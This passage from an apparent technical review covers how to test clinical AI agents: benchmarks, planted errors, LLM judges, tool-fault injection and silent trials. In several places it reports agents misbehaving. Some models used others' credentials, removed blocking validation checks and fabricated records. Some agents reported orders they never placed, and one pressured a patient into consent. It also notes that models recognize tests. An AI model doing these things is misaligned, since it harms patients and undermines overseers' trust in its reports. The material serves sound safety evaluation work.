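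Deployment also creates conditions that don't exist during earlier testing. Clinicians who see few errors may check the agent's work less, and the medical record gradually fills with notes that agents wrote, including their mistakes.

A hospital can anticipate some of these failures by having its own clinicians use the agent with simulated patients or in a small pilot. These exercises would probably catch vague instructions and awkward handovers. But clinicians who know they are in a short trial may check more carefully than they will after a year of routine use. Direct evidence is limited, but the premise that testing misses some failures is sound, because a test before deployment cannot show how people will respond to the agent after they have used it for a long time.

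### Whether better models would solve the problem

Models are improving quickly, and agents that make fewer errors will harm fewer patients. The best model in January 2025 passed just under 70% of the tasks in MedAgentBench. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, now an old model, passed 91% with *MedAgentBench v2*, which gave the agent new instructions, worked examples, a memory and simpler tools.

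However, the developers left the test environment unchanged, so the higher score is not evidence that a hospital's server would have saved the orders. Better performance also makes the remaining failures harder to find. By the rule of three, if the error rate is 1%, a tester who recognizes every failure needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. If the hospital responds to this tenfold improvement by having the agent handle ten times as many orders, the number of wrong orders stays the same.

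More capable models should carry less risk per order, but they also recognize tests more often. A hospital would still need evidence of how far the risk has fallen.

### Whether ordinary software has the same problem

Much of the argument applies to any program. The rule of three is not specific to AI, and ordinary software is also tested in imperfect environments. Bajaj cites the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which reported false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The auditors treated the system's output as the truth.

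Testers can infer more about untested cases from a test of an ordinary program than from a test of an agent. Suppose a program contains the rule "order 2 grams if the level is between 1.0 and 1.5". A tester can cover the whole range by trying values on either side of each limit and reading the code to confirm that it treats everything in between alike. An agent that handles a level of 1.4 correctly may still handle 1.3 differently, perhaps because a note in the chart affects its output, and nobody can rule this out by reading the model's billions of numerical settings.

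Mirto and colleagues list five differences between testing agents and testing conventional software. An agent may give different results when a tester repeats the same test. Its failures often arise from how its parts interact. Requirements such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to define exactly. The agent's surroundings keep changing, and a result obtained before release may not hold afterward. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison uses a simplified picture of software testing, and that the established methods remain necessary.

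Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a medical example of the second difference. Agents that rarely made up information when tested alone did so at rates approaching 14% once researchers connected them in a pipeline, because later agents had to fill gaps left by early errors. Conventional software has integration faults too, but its components do not usually invent plausible data when an input is missing.

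So the ordinary problem is more severe for agents. A partial remedy is to have conventional code apply the dosing rule, while the agent only identifies the patient and requests the calculation. Testers can then verify the dose in the traditional way.

### Whether better tests would be enough

Better tests can find more failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. The agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. A fixed set of tasks might have missed all of these.

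Tests can also become better at predicting how often a known failure will occur. When the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half from one model to the next, OpenAI's simulated deployment predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons. It was also more accurate than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. There were few comparisons, and the method can estimate rates only for failures that somebody has defined and a checker can detect.

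How far better tests can go depends on which of the five problems come from poor practice and which are limits in principle:

| Premise | What better practice can change | Limit in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Few tests, rare failures | More tests and better checkers lower the bound | No finite number of clean tests proves a rate of zero, and none gives a bound if d is 0 |
| Different environment | Developers can save orders, return proper errors and keep gaps in the records | They can remove only the differences they know about |
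| Faulty measurements | Independent audits and broader measures catch many errors | Every audit needs some outside standard, which may also be wrong |
| Recognition of tests | More realistic tests give the agent fewer clues | None, if the test matches real use exactly |
| Changes after deployment | Pilots and realistic instructions reveal some effects | Nobody can observe long-term reactions before long-term use |

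Most of the defects documented so far result from poor testing practice. A hospital should therefore not accept "no test is perfect" as an excuse from a vendor whose test environment discards the agent's orders. But as the last row shows, even with an excellent test, some failures will be found only after release.

OpenAI has far more resources for testing than most hospitals, but its existing tests missed failures in a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that these failures appeared during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

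## Introducing known errors to test agents and their checkers

The value of a clean test result depends on d, the share of failures that the checker detects. Ordinary runs can't reveal d, because a failure that the checker missed looks just like a success. Testers can measure it through fault injection, which means deliberately introducing known errors. They plant errors in the records of finished runs and count how many the checker notices. They can also plant errors in the responses that an agent gets from its tools, to see whether the agent copes.

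### The origin in software testing

The method comes from mutation testing, which *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains step by step. The tester makes copies of a working program, each with one small change, and calls these copies mutants. In a program that orders magnesium when the level is below 1.7 mg/dL, one mutant might order it when the level is 1.7 or below. The tester then runs the same tests on the original and the mutant. A test "kills" the mutant if the two give different results. Only a patient with a level of exactly 1.7 would do so here, so if the mutant survives, the tests include no such patient. The score for a set of tests is

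K / (M − E),

where M is the number of mutants, K is the number killed, and E is the number that behave exactly like the original on every input, so that no test could kill them.

A high score matters only if tests that catch planted errors also catch real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 357 real faults, which developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, with 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with a planted error. For 73% of the real faults, tests able to detect certain mutants would also detect the fault. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no counterpart among the mutants.

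The example program in the textbook chapter turned out to contain an error, although one of the chapter's authors used it regularly and believed it was correct. One test should have killed a mutant but didn't, because the original program already failed in the same way. Comparing a mutant with the original can't reveal an error that both contain, so the tester has to verify the original independently.

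### Planting errors in runs on patient records

Ghafouri took this precaution when testing LLM judges. Two agents with openly available models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, each attempted 315 MedAgentBench tasks twice, for 1,260 runs in total. A run could serve as an original only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Where the agents produced no suitable run, Ghafouri used a scripted one based on the benchmark's reference solutions. This gave 193 verified runs, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts.

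Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The errors were of eight types and used real patient numbers and valid clinical codes from the dataset. If an error changed a request for data, Ghafouri sent the altered request to a fresh server, so the copy contained the response the EHR would have returned. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal, to test whether judges reacted to any change.

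Ghafouri had six models judge every trajectory separately, without showing them which copy belonged to which original. The judges were Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma with medical training. Ghafouri varied their instructions and how much of each trajectory they saw, with four views ranging from the task and final answer alone to the full trajectory. Across eight combinations of view and instructions, the judges returned 32,112 verdicts.

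The table shows how often each type of checker caught each error. The six judges in the last column received the full trajectory and had to check each step, and their majority vote decided the verdict.

| Error | What changed in the copy | Copies | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Request or order uses another patient's number | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
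| Wrong dose | Dose is ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | Number stays the same but its unit changes | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | Order contradicts the laboratory result, or a needed order is missing | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped check | Laboratory lookup before the order is missing | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | Reasoning or answer contradicts the EHR's response | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
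| False completion | Order is missing but the answer still reports it | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | Valid code for a different test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader did well overall because it has reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. But it passed all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check, because the order in each was still correct. A developer who used that grader alone could train an agent to skip the check without seeing the agent's score drop.

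### Why recall misleads

The percentages in the table are recall, the share of faulty runs that a checker flags. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall, but its paired discrimination, Δ = P(flag | faulty) − P(flag | correct), is zero. For n pairs, Δ equals (b₁₀ − b₀₁)/n, where b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the original. If a judge flags only the faulty copy in 40 of 60 pairs and only the original in 4, its Δ is 0.6, whether it flags both copies or neither in each of the other 16 pairs.

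In Mohammadi's customer-support experiment, a judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of 400 trajectories, which gave it a recall of 99% and a Δ of −0.01. A larger judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's reply had a recall of 34% to 76% on four types of error that left the reply unchanged. When Mohammadi reran the larger judge on a newer version of the software that hosts the model, its recall on the same errors fell to between 20% and 26%. Its Δ was zero both times, so it had never been able to detect these errors. A developer who tracked only recall would have investigated a loss of ability that had not occurred.

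In Ghafouri's data, recall alone understates how much the judges improved when they saw the full trajectory. When asked for an overall verdict from only the task and final answer, they flagged 89% of the 12 most dangerous errors, mostly tenfold overdoses. With the full trajectory and the same instruction, they flagged 92%. All 12 errors were of types that leave the final answer unchanged, so when the judges saw only the task and answer, they must have flagged the correct originals just as often on average. Across all the correct runs, false alarms fell from 56% to 8% when the judges saw the full trajectory.

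### What the judges needed to see

The effect of each addition to the view is clearest when the instruction stays the same. These figures are averages over the six judges, all told to examine each step:

| View | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls added | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| EHR's responses added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
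| Agent's reasoning added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The earlier proof explains the zeros for unchanged answers but not the 0.00 for changed answers, which confirms that a judge can't detect a plausible wrong value from the closing report alone. Adding the EHR's responses raised Δ for misreported values by 0.64, because the judge could then compare the reported number with the real one.

With the full trajectory, Δ was 0.75 across all errors. The agent's reasoning added nothing to Δ overall and lowered it by 0.18 for misreported values. Ghafouri doesn't establish why, but it may be because the reasoning can repeat the false value as fact. *AgentRewardBench* lists misleading agent reasoning among the common causes of judges' errors. A hospital could reasonably withhold the agent's reasoning from the judge, at least for checking reported values, and keep it for investigators.

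A judge's instructions also matter, though less than what it sees. In Ghafouri's experiment, changing the instructions while keeping the view the same changed Δ by at most 0.10. Mohammadi found a larger difference with a more restrictive instruction. On errors outside the reply, a judge that saw every step reached a Δ of 0.69 when told to assess only the reply, compared with 1.00 when told to check each step.

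But a judge told to check each step may still not check the closing message. Mohammadi added an invented sentence to some replies, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. Of the four invented sentences, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. Misreported values were also the hardest errors for Ghafouri's judges to catch. Both results suggest giving the closing message a separate check, in which a program or a second judge compares each statement with the EHR's responses.

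Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B had the highest Δ, at 0.81. MedGemma reached only 0.73 and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge missed any. This is only one medical model and a small sample of overdoses, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a judge with medical training will be safer than a general one.

These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, which often missed false reports of completion even when they had full transcripts. Ghafouri's tasks are short, and each faulty copy contains one clear error, so the results probably reflect favorable conditions.

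### Combining judges with rules

The judges and the rule-based checker have different weaknesses. The judges caught every valid but wrong code, an error the checker has no rule to detect. The checker caught every skipped check and every false completion. Together, they detected 97% of the planted errors without using the benchmark's reference answers. One or the other caught every planted error of each type except misreported values, so the remaining 3% must all be misreported values, roughly one in five errors of that type.

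Adding more judges helped less, because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together reached a Δ of about 0.85. Mohammadi had one model judge each run three times and took the majority vote. The vote missed 42 invented sentences, and the model had missed 32 of them in all three attempts.

The 97% needs to be read with care because Ghafouri had used the rule-based checker to select the correct runs, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. A rule can look perfect under such conditions and still be impractical. For example, one of Mohammadi's rules required agents to call their tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 planted uses of a wrong tool and flagged none of the scripted correct runs. But when a language model did the work instead of a script, the rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that the main checker had passed.

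Ghafouri also applied the checker to the agents' own runs, with no planted errors. It flagged 9 (1.5%) of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader had approved. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify this decision. Corrupt success was much rarer than in the customer-service runs that Cao and colleagues examined, but the tasks here are shorter and leave fewer opportunities to break a rule. The 587 approved runs also provide little evidence about drug orders, because they probably contain few. Suitable agent runs were so scarce that 32 of the 34 verified runs that ordered a drug came from scripts.

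### How many warnings would be true

Even a good judge produces mostly false warnings if errors are rare. Let π be the share of runs with an error, s the share of those that the judge flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of correct runs that it flags. The share of warnings that are true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Gemma 3 27B had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. In 10,000 runs, this would give:

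| | 1% of runs faulty | 5% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty runs flagged | 85 | 425 |
| Correct runs flagged | 297 | 285 |
| All warnings | 382 | 710 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 22% | 60% |

Ghafouri gives 25% and 63%, based on unrounded rates. Five false alarms in the 193 correct runs, or 2.6%, would produce exactly those figures. Such a small change in the false-alarm rate has a visible effect, so the figures depend heavily on a handful of correct runs. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, so at 5% prevalence all of its warnings appear to be true. But the 95% confidence interval allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, and at that rate only 55% of the warnings would be true.

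Whether 22% is good enough depends on what happens after a warning. A reviewer who reads only the flagged runs would find an error in about one of every five, compared with one in a hundred among all runs, and would catch 85 of the 100 errors by reading 382 runs. If the hospital's software automatically blocked every flagged order, it would also block 297 correct ones, delaying some patients' treatment. The judge with the highest recall, gpt-oss 120B, would do worse in both cases. It caught 96% of planted errors but flagged 14% of correct runs, so at 1% prevalence only about 6% of its warnings would be true.

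In Ghafouri's experiment, judges were asked for the probability that a run was unsafe, but many reported high confidence for runs they considered safe. Hospitals might try to reduce false alarms by acting only on confident verdicts, but a program that used these numbers directly would have treated some of the safest-looking runs as the most dangerous.

### Giving agents faulty tools

Planting errors in finished runs tests only the checker. To test agents, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, made the tools fail while the agent was working. MedToolFault is the test. MedGuard is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and tries to recover from the failures, using only what the agent could also look up. The test covers six classes of failure:

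| Failure | What the agent receives | What MedGuard does | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | Rejection of a search term that the EHR no longer accepts | Reads the EHR's published description and corrects the request | 152 |
| Temporary outage | Service error | Retries a limited number of times | 255 |
| Old or incomplete data | Outdated result | Reads the authoritative record again, including later pages | 71 |
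| Wrong patient | Another patient's results | Compares patient references and requests the right record | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | Preliminary result that contradicts the final one | Checks the source and whether the result is final | 104 |
| Unclear write | Timeout after sending an order | Compares the record before and after | 120 |

Zhan and colleagues used 255 MedAgentBench tasks, 60 of which required a change to the record. Unlike the original benchmark, their version carried out the agent's orders, so they could inspect the resulting record. A run counted as a safe success only if

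Y = A × S × (1 − U) = 1,

where A is 1 if the answer is correct, S is 1 if the record contains every required change, and U is 1 if it contains a forbidden one, such as a duplicate or an entry for the wrong patient. The formula separates an agent that leaves out an order from one that places it twice. Both runs fail, but only the duplicate is an unsafe state.

They tested eight open models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, making nine configurations. On tasks that a configuration had solved with working tools, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault. Because every one of those runs was assigned a fault, the rates don't predict how often agents would fail in a hospital, where most requests succeed. But the rates do show that a good score with reliable tools is a poor guide to how an agent handles a faulty one.

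### Orders that may or may not have been saved

A timeout is the most instructive of these failures. In all 120 cases, the agent sent an order for 2 grams of magnesium and got the same message, that the outcome was unknown. In half of them, the EHR had saved the order before the message went out, so sending the order again would create a duplicate. In the other half, the EHR had not saved the order, so the patient would go untreated unless the agent sent it again.

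An agent that relies on the message alone can't do well on both. Suppose it resends with probability q. It is then right in a share q of the cases where the EHR lost the order, and in a share 1 − q of those where the EHR saved it. With equal numbers of both, the average is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever the value of q. A better model would not change this, just as a better judge can't separate two runs that look the same to it. The agent needs more evidence, and MedGuard gets it from the patient's record:

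1. Before sending the order, it lists all equivalent orders already in the record.
2. If a timeout follows, it makes the same list again and compares the two.
3. If there is exactly one new order, it treats the order as saved and doesn't resend it.
4. If there is no new order, it resends once.
5. If there are several new orders, or the check fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

The agent needs the list from before the order. If the patient had an identical order yesterday, an agent that checked the list only after the timeout would find that one and might conclude that today's order had gone through.

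With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created a duplicate order in the 60 cases where the EHR had saved the order. For Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, simply retrying after an error produced 51 duplicates, and the unaided agent produced five. But avoiding duplicates doesn't prove that an agent handled the order properly. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini created none even without MedGuard, though both performed poorly overall.

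The comparison works only if a saved order appears in the record immediately and nothing else is adding equivalent orders. Zhan and colleagues tested both assumptions with four models. When a saved order was temporarily hidden from MedGuard's check, all four models failed all 60 cases. Under its rules, MedGuard would treat the order as lost by the EHR and send it again. When another program added an equivalent order at the same time, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 60 of 120 cases with MedGuard, up from 3 without it.

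Both conditions could plausibly arise in a hospital, where several people and programs write to the same record. Zhan and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having the EHR tie each change in the record to the specific request that caused it. The agent could then check whether its own order had arrived.

### What MedGuard improved and what it made worse

MedGuard raised safe success under faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on tasks that each configuration could solve with working tools. Unsafe states fell for some models but rose for others. The table shows the models with published counts of unsafe states, out of 202 faulty runs where the task required changing the record. The success rates cover all 806 faults.

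| Model | Safe success without MedGuard | With MedGuard | Unsafe states without MedGuard | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

Unsafe states also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. A weak agent that gets past a tool failure may go on to place a wrong order, which would explain the results for Llama and Phi. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B less well, since that model had the highest success rate with MedGuard, at 88.6%. A hospital that looked only at success rates would have approved MedGuard for all of these models.

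Counting only unsafe states would be just as misleading. In additional tasks built on outside patient data, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5's unsafe states from 12 to none, but its successes also fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced the EHR's detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. The agent could no longer see what was wrong with its request, so it kept repeating the request and never placed the order, which left no unsafe state in the record.

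Zhan and colleagues tested whether instructions alone could make agents careful by giving some a checklist for verifying identity, evidence and the outcome of each order. MedGuard beat the checklist by 14 to 19 points for three of four models. For Qwen3.5, the checklist alone slightly reduced safe success, from 53.8% with no help to 51.2%. But on 100 outside questions that required only reading, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist for any of the four models. Its benefit over good instructions is therefore best established for the MedAgentBench tasks, which were used in most of the experiments.

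### How well planted errors represent real ones

A checker's detection rate can be measured exactly on planted errors, but it may differ for errors that agents make on their own. Mohammadi tested this on a small scale. A language model handled 60 customer-support cases, and a rule-based checker found that 13 had gone wrong, all because the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The seven failures it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which none of the planted ones did.

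The detection rate, d, affects the bound given by the rule of three. If the checker flags no errors in 300 tests, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.1% with d at 44/50 and about 2.2% with d at 6/13. Thirteen failures are too few for a reliable estimate, and the same model served as agent and judge. Even so, a hospital should treat a detection rate from planted errors as optimistic until it has compared it with the rate for real ones.

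Planted errors can be as hard to find as real ones, or harder. In ordinary software, Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated faults, called mutants, resembled real faults, while faults that people had inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. So whether planted errors make a checker look better or worse than it is depends on how testers make them. A study of clinical agents on the scale of Just and colleagues' would need several hundred real failures, each with a corrected version.

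Several features of the two clinical experiments also limit what they can show:

- Ghafouri planted one error per run. In practice, an agent that reads the wrong patient's chart may go on to report the wrong level and order the wrong dose. This could make the failure easier to spot, or harder if all the wrong details agree with one another. Zhan and colleagues did test repeated and combined tool failures, and MedGuard still helped three of the four models.
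- The tasks are short, and a judge that can follow eight steps may lose track in a run with hundreds.
- The models are open and fairly small, with at most 120 billion parameters for the judges and 20 billion for the agents in MedToolFault. Stronger judges would probably recognize more errors when the evidence is in view.
- No clinician reviewed Ghafouri's levels of potential harm, which come from fixed rules.

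### Errors that nobody thought to plant

A tester can plant only errors that somebody has imagined. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much a checker can miss for this reason. They studied rubrics, the lists of criteria that graders use to score AI answers to medical questions. They copied answers from OpenAI's o3 and planted one of 13 kinds of error in each copy without looking at the criteria. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

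The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the original and the faulty copy. The rubrics did best on HealthBench, where the paired AUROC was still only 0.599 (chance is 0.5). Clinicians agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics were among the worst at detecting them. A rubric can award points for recommending the right drug but have no criterion for the dose, so an answer that recommends a hundredfold overdose loses no points.

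Adding a criterion for each known kind of error helped graders catch 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But they also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after the grader's training data ended. The new criteria also covered exactly the errors that Farrow and colleagues had planted, and no one can write criteria that specific for an unknown error.

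Checking facts against outside sources depends less on anticipating errors. Farrow and colleagues had a program split each answer into claims and search the web for support. In 380 pairs of answers, one original and one with a planted error, that the rubrics had scored equally, the program flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those originals, so some of these flags may be correct, but a clinic would have to investigate them all.

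Testers sometimes use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If a checker finds a share r of the planted errors and k real ones, the estimated total of real errors is k/r. Ghafouri's rule-based checker found 71% of planted errors and nine real failures among the approved runs, which suggests about 13 in all. But most of the planted errors it missed were wrong codes and wrong units, kinds of error that the benchmark's grader had already screened out. Using the checker's 100% detection rate for skipped checks gives an estimate of nine. Errors of an unforeseen kind affect neither k nor r, so both estimates leave them out. For this reason, *Fault-Based Testing* warns against placing much confidence in such estimates, though it says they are better than guesswork.

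Developers can reduce the problem by having one team plant the errors and another build the checker, and by withholding some kinds of error until the checker is finished. The checker's detection rate on the withheld kinds is a better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar errors than its rate on the kinds its designers knew about. Real incidents can supply more kinds of error to plant. Mohammadi's planted errors did not include an agent stopping early and writing a convincing reply, but anyone repeating the experiment can now add this failure.

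## Simulation, silent trials and monitoring in hospitals

Hospitals already have a method for listing failures before they happen, and testers can use the list to choose which errors to plant. The method doesn't require a working agent, so it makes sense as a first step. Simulation, a silent trial and limited permissions can follow, and monitoring continues for as long as the agent is in use.

### Hazard analysis

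In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a process step by step and asks how each step could fail and what would then happen to the patient. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review, traces the method to aerospace engineering and proposes it for medical agents. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), where a D of 10 means that the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed. It deals first with the failures that have the highest product, S × O × D. An entry for the magnesium agent, with invented scores, might look like this:

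| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Read the latest magnesium level before ordering |
| Failure | Agent skips the lookup and uses a level of 1.4 from an earlier conversation |
| Effect | Patient whose level has risen to 1.9 gets magnesium they do not need |
| Severity | 7 |
| Likelihood | 4 |
| Difficulty of detection | 9, for a clinician who reads only the closing report |
| Priority | 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 |
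| New safeguard | Software blocks the order unless the tool calls include a lookup for this patient |
| Priority with the safeguard | 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 |

A pharmacist who opens the laboratory results would see the 1.9, so a team assuming that observer might score D at 3 and the failure's priority at 84. D is therefore hard to interpret unless the entry names the observer. Tests with planted errors can replace some of the guesswork in scoring D. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught all 38 runs with a skipped lookup, which supports a low D for the safeguard.

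Multiplying the scores can rank a minor problem above a more harmful one. A nuisance with scores of 3, 9 and 10 would get 270 and outrank the unneeded magnesium, though it could hardly hurt anyone. The team should therefore also look at severity on its own.

Boston and colleagues adapted FMEA to sort their monitors' findings, and replaced detectability with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. This change is reasonable for problems a monitor has already found, but a hospital that used this version for planning would lose the only score that concerns invisible failures. Their rules sent 243 of the 10,453 findings to people, a 43-fold reduction, but 220 of those were the false alarm about hidden macOS files, repeated once per run.

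FMEA can cover any kind of failure, including false completion and misbinding, but only if somebody on the team thinks of it. The argument for applying it to agents rests on its long use in other fields, and it is unclear how many agent failures a team would foresee.

### Conversations with simulated patients

Simulation can turn up failures that nobody listed. In *PatientAgentBench*, which a team at Amazon built, a language model writes each patient's record and background story. A simulated patient with one of six personalities then talks to the agent for up to 15 turns. The agent sees the record but not the story, so it has to ask the patient what is wrong. It has 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills, and their effects last for the whole conversation.

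Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read the full trajectory and the story, then grade six aspects of the agent's work from 1 to 5. An average of 3 or more is a pass. Ten models each went through the same 1,200 scenarios, and the table gives pass rates for four of the models. Triage means working out how urgently the patient needs care.

| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Triage |
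|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 32% |

The four strongest models passed clinical safety in 97% to 99% of conversations, while the weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, missed the pass mark in 44%. The accompanying text gives its failure rate as about one in six, a figure that probably includes only conversations with the lowest grade.

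A dashboard of completed tasks would show almost no difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, even though Gemini failed triage in 64% of conversations. Agents usually recognized obvious emergencies but did worse with routine requests from patients who had serious problems in the background. A patient with worsening symptoms and documented suicidal thoughts might ask only to change pharmacies. An agent that makes the change and asks nothing else has completed the task, and the patient has no reason to complain.

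The most common safety failure was also an omission. Agents recognized that a patient was suicidal but did not give a crisis line number. Qwen3-Next-80B often reported appointments or refills for which it had made no tool call, while the strongest models never did this.

### Long administrative workflows

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates the paperwork around care. Its 75 tasks cover requests to insurers for approval, the insurers' reviews, and care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and writes care plans. Agents work with 20 simulated applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents, and cannot undo a step once they hand it over. A run passes only if the resulting records pass fixed checks and an LLM judge approves the run.

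The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, passed 28.0% of tasks in an average run and 18.7% in all three runs. Newer models have since replaced those in the test. Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed runs by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | Agent made a wrong medical or procedural judgment |
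| Unfinished workflow | 23.3% | Agent never took a required final action |
| Stuck or stopped | 15.6% | Agent ran out of time, went in circles, closed the case early or refused to act |
| Policy | 13.2% | Agent misread a written rule |
| Tool use | 10.7% | Agent made faulty tool calls |
| Test software | 1.0% | The test itself broke |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | Agent made something up |

A stuck run or a broken tool call tends to leave a sign that something went wrong. Wrong judgments and misread rules, which together account for almost half of the failures, can produce a finished decision with no error message. A hospital that checked only for invented facts would catch very few of these failures.

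Another 337 failures show how a record can leave out what happened. A patient declined to join a care program, and the agent kept rewording and widening the offer until the patient said yes. The record would then show consent, and a reviewer would have to read the conversation to see how the agent obtained it.

Some failures appeared only when Chen and colleagues changed the set-up. An agent that prepared approval requests passed 30.4% of 23 tasks on its own, but none when a second agent played the insurer and both sides had to be correct. In another test, agents got all 25 approval cases at once and submitted no requests. They still scored 8%, probably because not submitting a request was the right outcome in two of the cases.

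### How far to trust simulated patients and records

Simulated patients can look convincing without being representative. Clinicians gave the patient records in *PatientAgentBench* the top rating for realism 97% of the time, and the conversations 89% of the time. But the designers deliberately chose a difficult mix of patients, two thirds of them classed as complicated, so the pass rates don't predict how often an agent would fail in a particular clinic. The designers also told the simulated patients to raise their most pressing concern first, whereas a real patient may mention chest pain last, or not at all.

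The grading adds more uncertainty. On clinical safety, the judges came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% of the sampled conversations. This measure counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, although a 2 is a fail and a 3 is a pass. The judges scored safety almost a point lower than the clinicians on average, so clinicians would probably have passed more conversations. Both judges were also among the models under test, though they did not see which model they were grading.

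There is less evidence that the χ-Bench grades are accurate. One healthcare worker checked nine runs and agreed with the judge on 66 of 69 criteria. When Chen and colleagues used a different judge, the best score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. They did not thoroughly compare the agents with human staff, so the low scores do not show that people would do better on the same tasks.

These weaknesses matter less when a developer uses simulation to discover kinds of failure or compare two versions of an agent. The Amazon team used its findings to rewrite an agent's instructions, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every aspect. Because the team tuned the agent to the benchmark's findings, that figure needs confirmation on scenarios the team didn't use to make the changes.

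### Silent trials

A silent trial replaces simulated patients with real ones. For the magnesium agent, it would work as follows.

1. The hospital gives the agent live tasks and current patient data.
2. Software stores the agent's reports and proposed orders, but keeps them out of the record and away from the clinicians treating the patient.
3. Clinicians care for the patient as usual.
4. Reviewers compare the agent's proposals with the laboratory results, the clinicians' orders and, where possible, what later happened to the patient.

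Reviewers should include cases in which the agent and the clinician agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

Silent trials can reveal how an agent handles missing results, late results and local habits of record-keeping. In 2022, Kwong and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto described a silent trial of a model that predicts obstruction in infants' kidneys. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients in the trial, before its predictions could affect care. The team traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

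That model made a single prediction per patient. Fan and colleagues found that silent deployment remains uncommon for medical agents, and agents also pose a problem that predictors do not. In normal use, the next state of the record depends on what the agent did:

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, agent's action).

In a silent trial, the clinician's action takes its place:

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, clinician's action).

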